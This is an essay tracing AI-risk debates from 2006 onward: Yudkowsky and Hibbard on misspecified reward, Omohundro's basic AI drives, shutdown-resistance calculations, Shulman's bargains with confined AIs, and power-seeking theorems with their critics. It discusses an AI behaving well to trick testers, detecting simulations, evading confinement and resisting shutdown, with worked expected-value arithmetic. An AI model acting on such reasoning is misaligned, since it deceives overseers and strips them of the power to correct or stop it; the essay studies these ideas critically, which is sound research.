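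Yudkowsky answered with a story about the US Army, warning that the story might be apocryphal. Researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to tell photographs of camouflaged tanks from photographs of empty forest. It correctly sorted 100 photographs that were not used in training, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would also classify a microscopic picture of a smiley face as a smiling face. If so, a superintelligence rewarded for smiles identified by that network might fill the galaxy with such pictures.

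The machine in this example behaves well at first without any deception. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so the mistaken target and the intended one lead to the same behaviour. The two targets lead to different behaviour once it can manufacture smiles itself, and by then it may be too intelligent for anyone to modify without its consent.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason. He said Yudkowsky's story required an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. He also complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns from rewards, with one primitive algorithm. The two argued about it on public mailing lists for ten days in June 2006.

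Yudkowsky first replied that an AI isn't given its code to review and reject if it seems wrong, because the AI *is* the code. He argued that a young AI cannot make molecular smileys, so programmers have no chance to mark them as mistakes. Once it can make them, correction comes too late, because the programmers' frowns are outweighed by a vast number of tiny smiles.

Hibbard asked whether this was supposed to be a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. He withdrew the idea of fixing the recognition of smiles in advance, and pointed to his design of 2004, in which the machine goes on learning from people what counts as happiness. He also listed six features of a stronger design that Yudkowsky ought to attack instead. One of them assigned the greatest possible unhappiness to anyone who had died, so that the machine would have no motive to kill unhappy people. (That the design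 needed such a clause is perhaps a point for Yudkowsky.)

Yudkowsky replied that he meant a failure of friendliness. He accepted that any superintelligence could tell a smiley from a human smile, since the two images are different strings of ones and zeros. But sorting them into "smile" and "not a smile" as the programmer would wish takes information that isn't in the images. Suppose the machine learns from three human smiles marked as right and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and cars marked as wrong. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits all fifteen examples, but so does a rule that also accepts smileys, and a bigger computer wouldn't help the machine choose between them. He thought the 2004 design had the same fault, since a machine that people reward by agreeing with it might build tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

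In his last message, Hibbard pointed out that people constantly rely on a shared understanding of categories, and that hardly anyone disagrees about what a human is. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify as people do if it was rewarded for agreeing with human classifications.

Hibbard was right that a superintelligence would know what people mean by a word, since intelligence helps with working that out. The smiley story misleads anyone who takes it to be about ignorance. But his last message depends on a major condition. The designers would have to make the machine's target real agreement with humans, rather than the signal that reports it. A machine could know that chirping speakers are not people and still build them because it is rewarded for chirps.

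Two years later, Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* quantified the difficulty. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into two groups. No practical set of examples could single out one of those ways. A program can learn only because it favours some rules over others, and the rules it favours may not be the ones its makers would choose. Yudkowsky added that the real problem is communicating to an AI what people mean by a word like "good", rather than coercing an AI that would prefer to follow its own desires, as novices think. In the terms of his 2001 book, this problem starts with a golem.

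One reader commented that a capable AI of this kind would not stay a golem for long. Pleasing its programmers would get it only a trivial number of smiles compared with what it could make later. Once it could foresee this, its overwhelming reason to behave well would be to trick them, and it might even tell them that it had understood what they really meant.

Programmers could catch the innocent version by testing it in a simulated world where it can manufacture smiles, but the version the reader described would have a reason to look for signs of a simulation and to behave well if it found any. The same mistake about smiles might therefore begin as an ordinary defect that good tests would reveal, and become a contest of intelligence with the programmers as the machine learned more about its situation.

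### Wolves, rooks and the weather

Yudkowsky relied mainly on comparisons to argue that a more intelligent AI would probably win. He thought people underrate intelligence because the word makes them think of clever professors instead of the difference between humans and mice. They then say that intelligence is no match for a gun, forgetting that intelligence produced guns. Early humans had unimpressive teeth and no claws, and nothing about them suggested that they would one day drive tanks. Humans beat lions and wolves because they "invented the battleground" instead of fighting on the animals' terms, and they developed weapons, such as rifles, that no wolf could have foreseen.

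Humans became dangerous to lions by accumulating tools and knowledge over thousands of generations, while the lions did nothing to stop them, and an unarmed person shut in with a lion still loses. An AI's programmers already have tools, and they can examine and change the AI while it is weak, which no lion could do to a human. I doubt the comparison would persuade anyone that the stronger mind wins from every starting position, but it does suggest that the weaker one may not see how it will lose.

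Chess has a different weakness as a comparison, because both sides start with the same pieces. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, by titotal, lists Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, at a rating of 2,853 and the program Stockfish 14 at an estimated 3,549. By the usual rating formula, titotal would beat Carlsen about once in 24,000 games. That implies a rating of about 1,100 for titotal and roughly one win in a million against Stockfish, although the formula is crude for gaps this large. These odds depend on the equal start. If Stockfish has only its king and the opponent has a king and two rooks, any beginner who has learned the standard checkmate will win every time.

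The builders of an AI start with most of the advantages. They own the computer, control its electricity and decide whom it can talk to. The comparison with wolves only partly answers this point. An AI might gain advantages that its builders had never heard of, but it would have to get them from somewhere, and early on it might have to acquire them under observation.

Chess also differs from an escape in that both players can see the whole board. An AI planning an escape would have to guess which alarms work and how the guards will react, and the guards would have to guess what it is planning. In the discussion of titotal's experiment, one reader argued that under this much uncertainty, greater intelligence may help only on average and over a long time. Someone much cleverer than a meteorologist would still struggle to forecast the weather a year from now any better.

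How much this helps the guards depends on the number of rounds. Suppose the more intelligent side wins each round 55% of the time. It would win a majority of 101 rounds about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 rounds more than 99.9% of the time. An AI that could make many small gains without giving itself away would therefore be in a much stronger position than one whose escape depended on a single gamble.

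### Why a reactor appears in the argument

The builders' early advantage helps less if it disappears quickly. Yudkowsky used a nuclear reactor to explain how that might happen, although a reactor is the standard example of a hazard that does not plan.

In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite, in a squash court in Chicago. Fermi calculated that k, the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off, would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. The crew finished layer 57 on 1 December and locked the neutron-absorbing control rods in place. The next day they withdrew the last rod in stages, and each time the neutron count rose and levelled off, as Fermi had predicted. An emergency rod then dropped and stopped the reaction, and the team broke for lunch. That afternoon the count kept rising without levelling off because k had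 passed 1.

The pile was running with k at about 1.0006. At 0.9994, a single fission would have led to about 1,667 in all (1 divided by 0.0006) before the reaction died out. At 1.0006, the number of fissions has no such limit and doubles about every 1,155 generations, which takes little time because each generation is so short. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI's improvements to itself might behave similarly. Researchers could add to its abilities slowly and steadily, like bricks added to the pile, until each improvement led on average to slightly more than one further improvement. From then on, the AI would improve at the speed of computers, however slow the research had been.

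Yudkowsky used the reactor only for this point about speed. A chain reaction can run away without having a goal, and the same arithmetic applies to neutrons and to improvements. The reactor would be a badly misleading model of the contest between an AI and its safeguards, because everything that kept the squash court safe relied on the pile being passive. Fermi could calculate in advance which layer would make the pile critical, the counter gave accurate readings, and the pile could not detect the emergency rod or interfere with it. An AI that crossed its own threshold might be able to detect its safeguards and interfere with them.

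The model's weak point is k. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, k drops below 1 and progress levels off, perhaps after many improvements. Fermi had a theory of the chain reaction and a counter to measure it, but nothing comparable existed for AI. Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't offer a precise calculation. He thought large jumps were likely, and he also recommended planning for them because a plan that assumed slow growth would fail catastrophically if growth was fast. The economist Robin Hanson began arguing with him about such jumps in 2008. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the question in terms of returns on investment and asked each side to specify the curves it believed in so that historical evidence could contradict them.

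### Insufficient or worthless?

Yudkowsky wrote that a method of making AI Friendly must not assume that programmers can monitor or rewrite the AI against its will, or threaten it with superior force. Nor must it assume that they will keep control of the button they use to reward the AI, since a smarter AI could take it from them. He called such measures auxiliary and wrote that the primary precaution should be an AI that chooses not to hurt people. In *Niceness is the first line of defense* (2017), he described confinement as a backstop and advised designers to begin by working as if it did not exist, so that it would not distract them.

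A backstop can be well worth having, and builders can install one without relying on it. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of having a harmful goal, and confinement would stop such an AI three times in ten. Confinement then cuts the risk from 20% to 14%. But if it also makes the builders careless, so that the chance of a harmful goal rises to 30%, the risk becomes 21% (0.3 × 0.7), slightly worse than with no confinement. Nobody knows the real figures, and confinement would probably work less often as the AI improved.

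As in his 2001 book, Yudkowsky accepted that safeguards could work temporarily, during the stage of development when the programmers are more cunning than the AI and can change its code without its consent.

Yudkowsky's preference for goals over barriers resembles a distinction in computer security. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, an ordinary paranoid programmer hides the password file in a specially protected part of the disk. Someone with a security mindset is bothered by having to assume that nobody can read the file, however well it is protected. Similarly, a stronger barrier stops the escapes that its builders have imagined. If the AI doesn't want to escape, they don't need to imagine any, but they must then assume that they got its goals right.

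*Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, a later forum post, considers the opposite approach of making the rest of the world secure against unfriendly AIs. The post is pessimistic, noting that even dedicated security software such as OpenSSH has had flaws that left the systems running it vulnerable. Secure systems also would not stop an AI from talking someone out of their own goals with a convincing but mistaken argument. To guard against that, a designer would have to specify which changes of mind count as attacks, which is nearly as hard as specifying what a Friendly AI should want.

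### Staying out of the contest

Yudkowsky therefore wrote that the comparison with other species suggests the only defence against a hostile AI is not to build one. He told designers to assume, for safety's sake, that the AI will have something like magical powers, and to reject any design that would hurt people if it did. This assumption was a way to test designs, like calculating whether a bridge would survive an absurdly heavy lorry, and did not commit him to predicting that an AI would have such powers.

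Yudkowsky took bridge-building as his model for how to succeed. A mathematical theorem rules out any general method for predicting what an arbitrary computer program will do. But an engineer can say that a bridge will carry 30 tons without predicting how every possible structure would behave, because he picks a design he understands and leaves a margin for error. Yudkowsky wanted AI builders to do the same, by choosing an optimization process that they could justifiably say would have good effects.

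The philosopher Colin Allen found this unhelpful. His commentary accompanies *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a shortened version of the chapter, published in 2012, that ends before the passage on systems that search for ways around their own security. Allen found no fault with the advice to choose the right target and to beware of tests that don't match real conditions, but he compared it to telling an investor to buy low and sell high. He pointed out that engineers modify inherited designs and go through cycles of testing and refinement. The risks, he argued, might differ a good deal depending on whether superhuman AI grew out of self-driving cars or military robots, but Yudkowsky had asked readers to "flash forward" to a time when it already existed.

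Much of this criticism is fair. Someone who recommends a stronger box can at least start building it, but the chapter puts the AI's goals first and contains very little about how to get them right. In his exchange with Hibbard, Yudkowsky had admitted that he could think of hardly any positive proposals in his own 2001 book that he still considered correct. But he expected testing and refinement to fail, because an AI with the wrong target might pass every test until nobody could refine it any longer. Allen did not address that point.

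Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, objected to the goal of friendly AI itself, arguing that people should not want to be the pets of superintelligent computers, however kind. Yudkowsky's plan avoids a fight by making sure that the AI, as the stronger party, means well, but this does not answer the objection to having a master at all.

Never building a superintelligence would avoid both having to fight one and being ruled by one, but Yudkowsky thought that giving up a technology usually requires everyone's cooperation, which he considered impossible to get. Enriched uranium is rare and the plants that make it are easy to see, while computers were already in people's watches and dishwashers. He compared a strategy that fails if even one person defects to dealing cards and hoping that the ace of clubs never turns up. Friendly AI might need to succeed only once, in one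 place, but someone would have to build it correctly on the first try, before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard.

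## 2007 to 2008: Omohundro's argument that ordinary goals lead an AI to resist control

Yudkowsky's warning about systems that look for ways to defeat their own security did not explain why an AI would start looking. Steve Omohundro, whose company Self-Aware Systems was working on AI that could improve itself, offered a general reason in the autumn of 2007. He argued that a goal as harmless as playing chess could lead a system to oppose its operators.

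Omohundro made the argument in a San Francisco talk in September 2007, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), and in a long paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007). The best-known version is in a shorter paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008).

In March 2008 Omohundro had ten minutes to present his argument at a conference in Memphis. Another speaker, Ron Arkin, had just suggested that some of the audience might wish he were discussing chess machines instead of the ethics of military robots. Omohundro replied that even a chess robot could do harm. According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), without very careful design the robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

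Omohundro used "intelligent system" to mean one that takes whatever actions in the world are most likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is and however the system works inside. He called the resulting tendencies "drives" by analogy with human drives, and compared his hypothetical chess-playing robot to a sociopath obsessed with chess. His reasoning does not depend on these rather anthropomorphic comparisons.

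### Self-improvement and rational choice

A change that makes a robot's software more efficient improves every game it plays afterwards. Suppose a robot plays one game a day, and could stop for ten days to rewrite its program and then play 20% more games a day. Over 100 days, it would play 108 games (90 × 1.2) with the rewrite instead of 100. Over 30 days, it would play only 24 (20 × 1.2) instead of 30, so it would do better to leave its program alone. The rewrite increases the number of games only if the robot has more than 60 days in total.

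Operators might try to prevent such changes by denying the robot access to its own code. Omohundro answered that an intelligent system "will treat any barriers as problems to solve". He also considered giving it a revulsion to altering its code, but thought it might then build a second program to do the computing it was avoiding, or add a new layer on top of the old code and alter that. The revulsion applies only to altering the existing code, and the system's goal still favours the result of doing so, so the system finds another way to achieve it.

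Omohundro also expected self-improvement to make a system's choices more consistent. He imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person would drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up better off by his own standards, and a swindler could charge him for every leg of the trip. Von Neumann and later economists had proved that an agent without this kind of weakness must act as if it gave each outcome a number, its *utility*, and chose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

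Evolution corrects only the weaknesses that animals encounter. Omohundro remembered a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and flew into it for hours every day for a month. A self-improving system could look for such weaknesses in itself in advance, and he expected it to remove any that didn't take too many resources to fix.

But consistent preferences can have any content. An agent that ranks "the operator pressed the switch and I stopped" above every other outcome is as consistent as one that ranks winning at chess highest. The theorem gives some reason to expect an advanced system to pursue its goal efficiently, but none to expect that goal to conflict with an off-switch.

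### Protecting the goal

A robot that rewrites its own program could change its goal by mistake. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that an agent judges a change to its goal by the goal it already has. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books until a random fault, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. By the agent's original goal, this would be worse than breaking down, so he expected it to make copies of that goal and lock them away. An agent with a mistaken goal would judge an operator's correction by that goal too, so it would have the same reason to guard against the operator as against the arsonist.

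Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent might rewrite its goal if the goal was about the contents of its own memory, a design he thought nobody was likely to want. An agent short of storage might delete parts of its goal that it never expected to use. In a conflict, an agent might give itself a desire for revenge and reveal this to its opponents, so they would expect it to retaliate even at a loss to itself. Omohundro credited this third exception to Carl Shulman.

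*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) also concedes that a system may accept payment, or even a change of goal, if the alternative is shutdown. For example, a robot that would otherwise never play chess again will play more chess if it agrees to spend half its time on checkers. An agent protects its goal only as a means of achieving it, so it may give up part of the goal if that gets it more of what it wants now.

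### Self-protection and resources

A chess-playing robot can't play chess once somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to stay on. Omohundro told the San Francisco audience that the programmer would discover that "the damn thing is trying to protect itself from being shut off!" In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), he recalled that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this argument, although people at some of his early lectures had stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him.

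The 2013 piece lists precautions that such a system might take. It could store its data in several places, because damage tends to be local, and defend itself against intrusion, deception and manipulation. Many of these precautions are sensible engineering, and a bank's computers already have some of them. They become a problem when the system uses them against an operator trying to regain control.

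The last drive is to acquire resources. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, matter and usable energy, so a chess robot that plans far enough ahead has a reason to build a spaceship to get them. Omohundro pointed out that the robot has no particular reason to care whom it hurts in the process. But he also thought that a weak system might protect itself by scrambling its energy in a way that only it could reverse. A stronger system would then gain more from trading with the weak one than from conquering it.

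### "Unless explicitly counteracted"

Omohundro was advising designers, not predicting that every advanced AI would behave like this. *The Basic AI Drives* defines the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He had told the San Francisco audience that a system need not follow a drive that contradicts its top-level goals, although refusing has an economic cost. A chess robot whose goal gives enough weight to stopping on request will stop, even though it then plays less chess.

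Omohundro doubted that barriers would work if they left an AI's goal unchanged, and he compared building them to playing whack-a-mole. He thought designers should accept that these systems will improve themselves, and should choose the systems' values with great care. He compared this to the work of the American founders, who first decided what kind of life they wanted and then designed a constitution to secure it.

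Explicitly counteracting these tendencies is hard, however, because designers have to know which ones their chosen goal will produce and how much weight will outbalance each one. Omohundro also welcomed some of the tendencies, such as a drive towards creativity, so designers could not simply suppress them all.

### When it pays to resist

In the 2007 talk, Omohundro said that a rational agent would do "almost anything" to avoid dying. That was an exaggeration even on his own assumptions, because the agent has to weigh what it would lose by dying against what it would have to give up to survive.

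Suppose an agent can earn 1 unit of whatever it values each day for 100 days, but there is a 50% chance that its operators will switch it off after day 10. If it doesn't resist, it gets 10 units for certain and has an even chance of getting the other 90, so it can expect 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 55 units on average.

It could instead spend *c* units on preventing the shutdown. This works nine times in ten, and the agent then gets all 100 units. Otherwise the original odds apply, and it can expect 55 units. Resisting is therefore worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 55 − *c*, or 95.5 − *c*, so the agent resists whenever *c* is below 40.5.

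That limit is the chance that resistance works, times the chance of shutdown, times the units at stake (0.9 × 0.5 × 90). The calculation is the same whether the units are chess games, theorems or cured patients. In this sense the reason to resist is as general as Omohundro claimed, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise treats the human power to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal. The strength of the reason depends on numbers that designers may be able to change.

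If the agent's goal ends on day 10, it loses nothing by being switched off afterwards. Accepting the switch is worth 10 and resisting is worth 10 − *c*, where *c* is the value lost by resisting, so the agent does not resist if *c* is above zero.

Compensation can have the same effect. Suppose the agent receives *k* units, in a form that counts towards its goal, if the operators switch it off. Accepting is then worth 55 + 0.5*k* and resisting is worth 95.5 + 0.05*k* − *c*, so the limit on *c* falls to 40.5 − 0.45*k*. With 45 units of compensation, the agent resists only if resisting costs less than 20.25. With 90 units, which replaces everything it would lose, it has no reason to resist.

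The operators can also offer too much compensation. If they offer 100 units, shutdown leaves the agent with 110, more than it could get by working to the end, so it has a reason to provoke them into using the switch. If they offer too little, or promise 90 to an agent that only half believes them, it still has some reason to resist.

### What the argument takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the agent's goal is stable. On day 10, the 90 later units matter to the agent only because it already values what it will be producing on day 100. A system whose aims changed from day to day might have no reason to protect its future output.

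It also assumes that the agent plans far ahead. If the agent values each day's unit 10% less than the previous day's, the last 90 days are worth only about 3.5 units to it on day 1, and the limit on *c* drops from 40.5 to about 1.6.

Omohundro's argument also requires the agent to know about the switch. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves it searches. That is true of ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro was writing about systems that choose actions in the world and can predict at least some of the effects. His chess robot is much more capable than a chess program, and the similar names make his argument sound more applicable to existing software than it was.

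Finally, the agent must place too little value on obedience. If it counts disobeying the operators as a loss of *v* units, it resists only when *c* + *v* is below 40.5, so a *v* of 41 would be enough to prevent resistance. But longer tasks require a higher value. If the same agent expected to work for 10,000 days, the limit would be 0.9 × 0.5 × 9,990, or about 4,500. Designers who tested it on short tasks, where it had little to gain by disobeying, might wrongly conclude that it was obedient.

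### Shulman on fighting and bargaining

Omohundro's worst cases involve an AI strong enough to take what it wants. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered AIs that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of doing so. A lower chance of success reduces the danger both directly and by giving the AI less reason to try. Shulman argued that whether such an AI attacks depends on how it values cooperation compared with successful and failed aggression.

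The shutdown example doesn't capture this, because an agent that fails to resist loses only *c*. Suppose instead that the operators always switch the agent off after day 10 if its resistance fails. If resistance succeeds with probability *q*, it is worth 100*q* + 10(1 − *q*), or 10 + 90*q*, before costs, while accepting is still worth 55. An agent with less than a 50% chance of success therefore leaves the switch alone even if resisting is free. Under the original assumptions, an agent with only a 10% chance would have resisted at any cost below 4.5 units.

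The operators can widen this safe range by making cooperation more attractive. If they promise an extra 20 units to an agent that does not resist, and the agent believes them, resisting is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 72%.

Salamon's related talk, *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, presents work that was mostly Shulman's. It describes a confined AI that, if it tries to escape, has an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance of being caught and shut down. Its keepers offer it a reward for staying. Depending on how the AI values quantity, it may prefer the reward to trying to escape, even if the reward is tiny compared with the universe.

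Suppose the AI wants copies of a particular genome. If it wants as many as the universe can hold, a 10% chance of getting the whole universe is worth 100 billion times as much to it as a guaranteed trillionth. If it wants no more copies than a trillionth of the universe can hold, the guaranteed trillionth is worth ten times as much as the 10% chance.

Shulman therefore suggested building AIs whose demands people could easily satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI would gain by cooperating and what it would gain by winning. Salamon warned that the AI might doubt that people would keep their promises, and that no trade would be possible once it thought it was more likely to escape than to be rewarded. She thought the scheme was worth investigating but did not want anyone to rely on it.

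*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, calculates how large a payment such a bargain would require. The paper gives an AI the utility function *u* = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), where *w* is its wealth in dollars. Utility rises quickly at first but never exceeds 1, so the AI gains little from enormous wealth. If it believes that rebellion has a 50% chance of succeeding and that people have a 51% chance of honouring a promised payment, an offer of about $394, or roughly ten cents a day, is enough to secure its cooperation. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would need more than half the universe.

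If the AI's estimate of the chance that people would pay fell by one percentage point, to 49%, the small price would no longer be enough. Nor would any larger sum, because even unlimited wealth has a utility of only 1. Forethought also warned against making the AI too averse to risk, because it might then prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to waiting for a larger but less certain wage.

### Proofs about resources

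Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, treated Omohundro's argument as a prediction based on philosophical argument and expert judgement. In 2016, at a workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Benson-Tilsen and Soares presented proofs of part of the argument in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model divides a universe into separate regions. An agent can act in each region, though some actions require resources, and it follows the feasible plan that leads to the final state it values most.

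Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, perhaps where people live, and some plan there produces new resources and replaces whatever it uses, as solar panels eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. If the agent can carry out this plan with resources that an optimal plan leaves idle, at least one optimal plan exploits the region. If the new resources also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, every optimal plan exploits it.

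This holds even if the agent cares a little about the region. Suppose the region's condition can change the agent's utility by at most 5 units, and the agent can get at most 100 units elsewhere without the region's resources. If those resources would let it get more than 105 elsewhere, every optimal plan still exploits the region.

Greater concern for a region may not help its inhabitants either. Benson-Tilsen and Soares imagined a universe of ones and zeros in which the agent values ones. It can burn a bit for energy, which it can use to turn a zero into a one. As long as there are enough zeros elsewhere, it burns all, or all but one, of the bits in a region it is indifferent to. In a region it does value, it burns zeros or turns them into ones until at most one zero remains, even if the inhabitants like zeros.

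They used the model to answer critics who thought that powerful AIs would cooperate because cooperation is useful for most goals. In the model, the agent trades only while trade brings it more than force would. They also answered the suggestion that an AI would leave the Earth alone because space has far more energy. The agent can take energy from both, so the critics would have to show that exploiting the Earth uses more resources than it yields.

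Benson-Tilsen and Soares admitted that their proofs concern an agent that always finds the best plan, whereas real systems have to approximate. The agent also stands outside its universe, so switching it off is awkward to represent. The theorems therefore support Omohundro's claim about resources well for this idealised agent, but they support his claim about self-protection only indirectly.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

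Alexander Turner and colleagues modeled shutdown explicitly in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. One of these states is shutdown, which the agent can never leave.

In a very small case, the agent can either shut down or enter a room and settle permanently in one of two places. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and a place in the room gets it in the other four. With 99 places in the room, shutdown would get the highest reward in only one of every 100 orders.

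Turner's theorems generalise this counting. They apply when the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of all those available after another, and the agent cannot reach either set of futures in any other way. Whatever one believes about the rewards, at least as many rearrangements of them then favour the action with more options as favour the other. A shut-down agent has only one future, so avoiding shutdown tends to be optimal.

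They defined power roughly as how well an agent could expect to do from a given state, averaged over the goals it might have. An appendix gives an example in which moving to a state with power 3/4 is less likely to be optimal than moving to a state with power 2/3. The theorems about options are therefore more than a restatement of the definition, and "power-seeking" is a loose summary of them.

### Objections from 2025 and 2026

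In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argued that these results fall well short of showing that AI will disempower humanity. Money would help with many of his goals, he wrote, but that does not mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many AIs would pursue power so far, and with so little regard for anything else, that they would permanently disempower people to get it.

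He also questioned the counting. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a person who would rather rob her, but this does not show that he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do multiplies the number of ways to rearrange his values so that he prefers a crime, but it does not make him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, the share of possible goals that favour staying on is a poor guide to the goals that training will produce.

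Thorstad gives an example that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most rearrangements favour going there. Either designers can make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same. In the second case, counting states is not a good way to predict how an agent would respond to shutdown.

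This is a serious objection to using the theorems as forecasts. It weakens Omohundro's original argument less, because that argument does not depend on counting possible goals. The agent in the shutdown example has a particular goal, knows what it would lose from the switch, and resists because 40.5 is more than *c*. Thorstad would help the old lady because he values her welfare, and an agent that valued obedience enough would likewise accept the switch. Thorstad thought that a capable system with imperfect moral training could reliably reach the right conclusion, while Omohundro thought that designers would have to work hard to achieve this.

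Thorstad also complained that Turner and colleagues had moved from a claim about world domination to a lesser claim about avoiding shutdown. But an AI that avoids shutdown is still a serious problem for anyone relying on an off-switch, and it could keep its operators from switching it off without any ambition to rule them.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a more moderate conclusion. *The Veto Variable* summarises him as finding that an agent with randomly chosen desires is only biased towards certain choices, not guaranteed to make them. Thorstad reports that Gallow also argued that disempowering humans might close off options, because the AI would have fewer agents to interact with. A bias could still matter a good deal if people built many systems or gave one system many opportunities, but it would not support the claim that any particular AI will resist control.

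Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for most goals. He thought the idea might be of limited use for prediction, because we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its final goals. For example, a chess robot choosing between more computers and more electricity may need both, and which one makes it more powerful depends on its goal. Tarsney expected the idea to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Shulman's bargains fail with much the same agents, because they would gain the least from anything people could offer.

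## 2008 to 2017: disputes over whether there would be a contest and how to avoid one

Shulman's bargains break down with an AI that has a good chance of taking everything. In late 2008 Robin Hanson, who teaches economics at George Mason University, doubted that any single AI would get into that position. He and Yudkowsky argued about it in a long series of blog posts, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) reprinted as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly.)

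### One prisoner or a hundred

The comparison with a prisoner assumes an inmate cleverer than anyone outside the cell. If a hundred AIs of similar ability worked for different owners, one that turned on its owner would also have to deal with the other ninety-nine. Whether there would be a single opponent therefore depends on whether one AI can become far more capable than people and all other AIs.

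That depends largely on how fast AIs improve. A six-month lead over its nearest rival makes an AI about 19% more capable if abilities double every two years, but 64 times as capable if they double every month. Overtaking the whole world is harder. Hanson measured capability by something like economic output, so an AI that could take over would have to match billions of people. Starting from the level of one person, it would need about 33 doublings to match ten billion. Even if everyone else stood still, that would take 66 years at the slower rate, but less than three at the faster one.

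Hanson understood Yudkowsky to be predicting an even faster change, in which an AI would go from unimportant to unstoppable in about a week. Since the AI would start well below the level of a person, he estimated that this would take more than sixty doublings, or one every two or three hours. He knew of no trend or historical example that suggested such a rate, and most AI researchers he had talked to didn't expect it.

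Hanson offered a test case from the 1960s. Douglas Engelbart's team built computer tools, including the mouse and a working hypertext system, and used them to build better tools. Hanson thought it would be hard to find better conditions for a small group to race ahead. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He expected AI to develop in the same way, with leaked information and shared standards keeping competitors fairly close together.

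Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had left the engineers' brains unchanged, whereas an AI could redesign the mind doing the designing. He also said his argument did not depend on the AI's rise taking only a week. He imagined some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, followed by rapid improvement, and thought a two-year rise would still be fast enough. Hanson pointed out that if other people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

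The longer the rise takes, the more Yudkowsky's case depends on people keeping a secret, which is a much more ordinary matter than superintelligence. Hanson's case also has a weak point, because Engelbart's failure is evidence about tools that people have to operate, and weaker evidence about a program that can do the research itself.

### Would machines keep human laws?

Yudkowsky thought that an AI with a decisive lead would take over the universe rather than share its technology and trade, unless its goals gave some weight to people. Sharing and trading might be worth 10 units to it, while taking over might be worth 1,000.

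These numbers are only illustrative. If an AI gets 10 from not attacking, 1,000 from a successful attack and nothing from a failed one, it does better by attacking whenever its chance of success is above 1%, so it wouldn't need much of a lead. Shulman questioned the assumption that an AI would value success so highly. An AI that gains little from vast resources might value not attacking at 10 and success at 11, and would then attack only if its chance of success was above about 91%.

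Hanson had a different worry about treating AI as a fight one side wins outright. He argued that any new technology can look like a total war, and that it becomes one as soon as a powerful group believes it is. A project that announces a plan for its AI to take over the world could therefore provoke a damaging conflict even if the AI had no chance of succeeding.

Yudkowsky accepted that fears of this kind can be self-fulfilling, but only for some technologies. He argued that if progress is smooth, nobody pulls away even without sharing. If it is steep, one group pulls away unless everyone shares, so what people expect of each other matters a great deal. If there are cliffs, where progress jumps suddenly, one group gets the chance to take over even when everyone has been sharing. He put nanotechnology in the second category and AI in the third. He also resented the talk of war, because he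 wanted to base an AI's values on those of humanity as a whole, not on its programmers' opinions. He wrote "Your enemy is yourself", meaning that the programmer's real opponent was his own capacity for mistakes.

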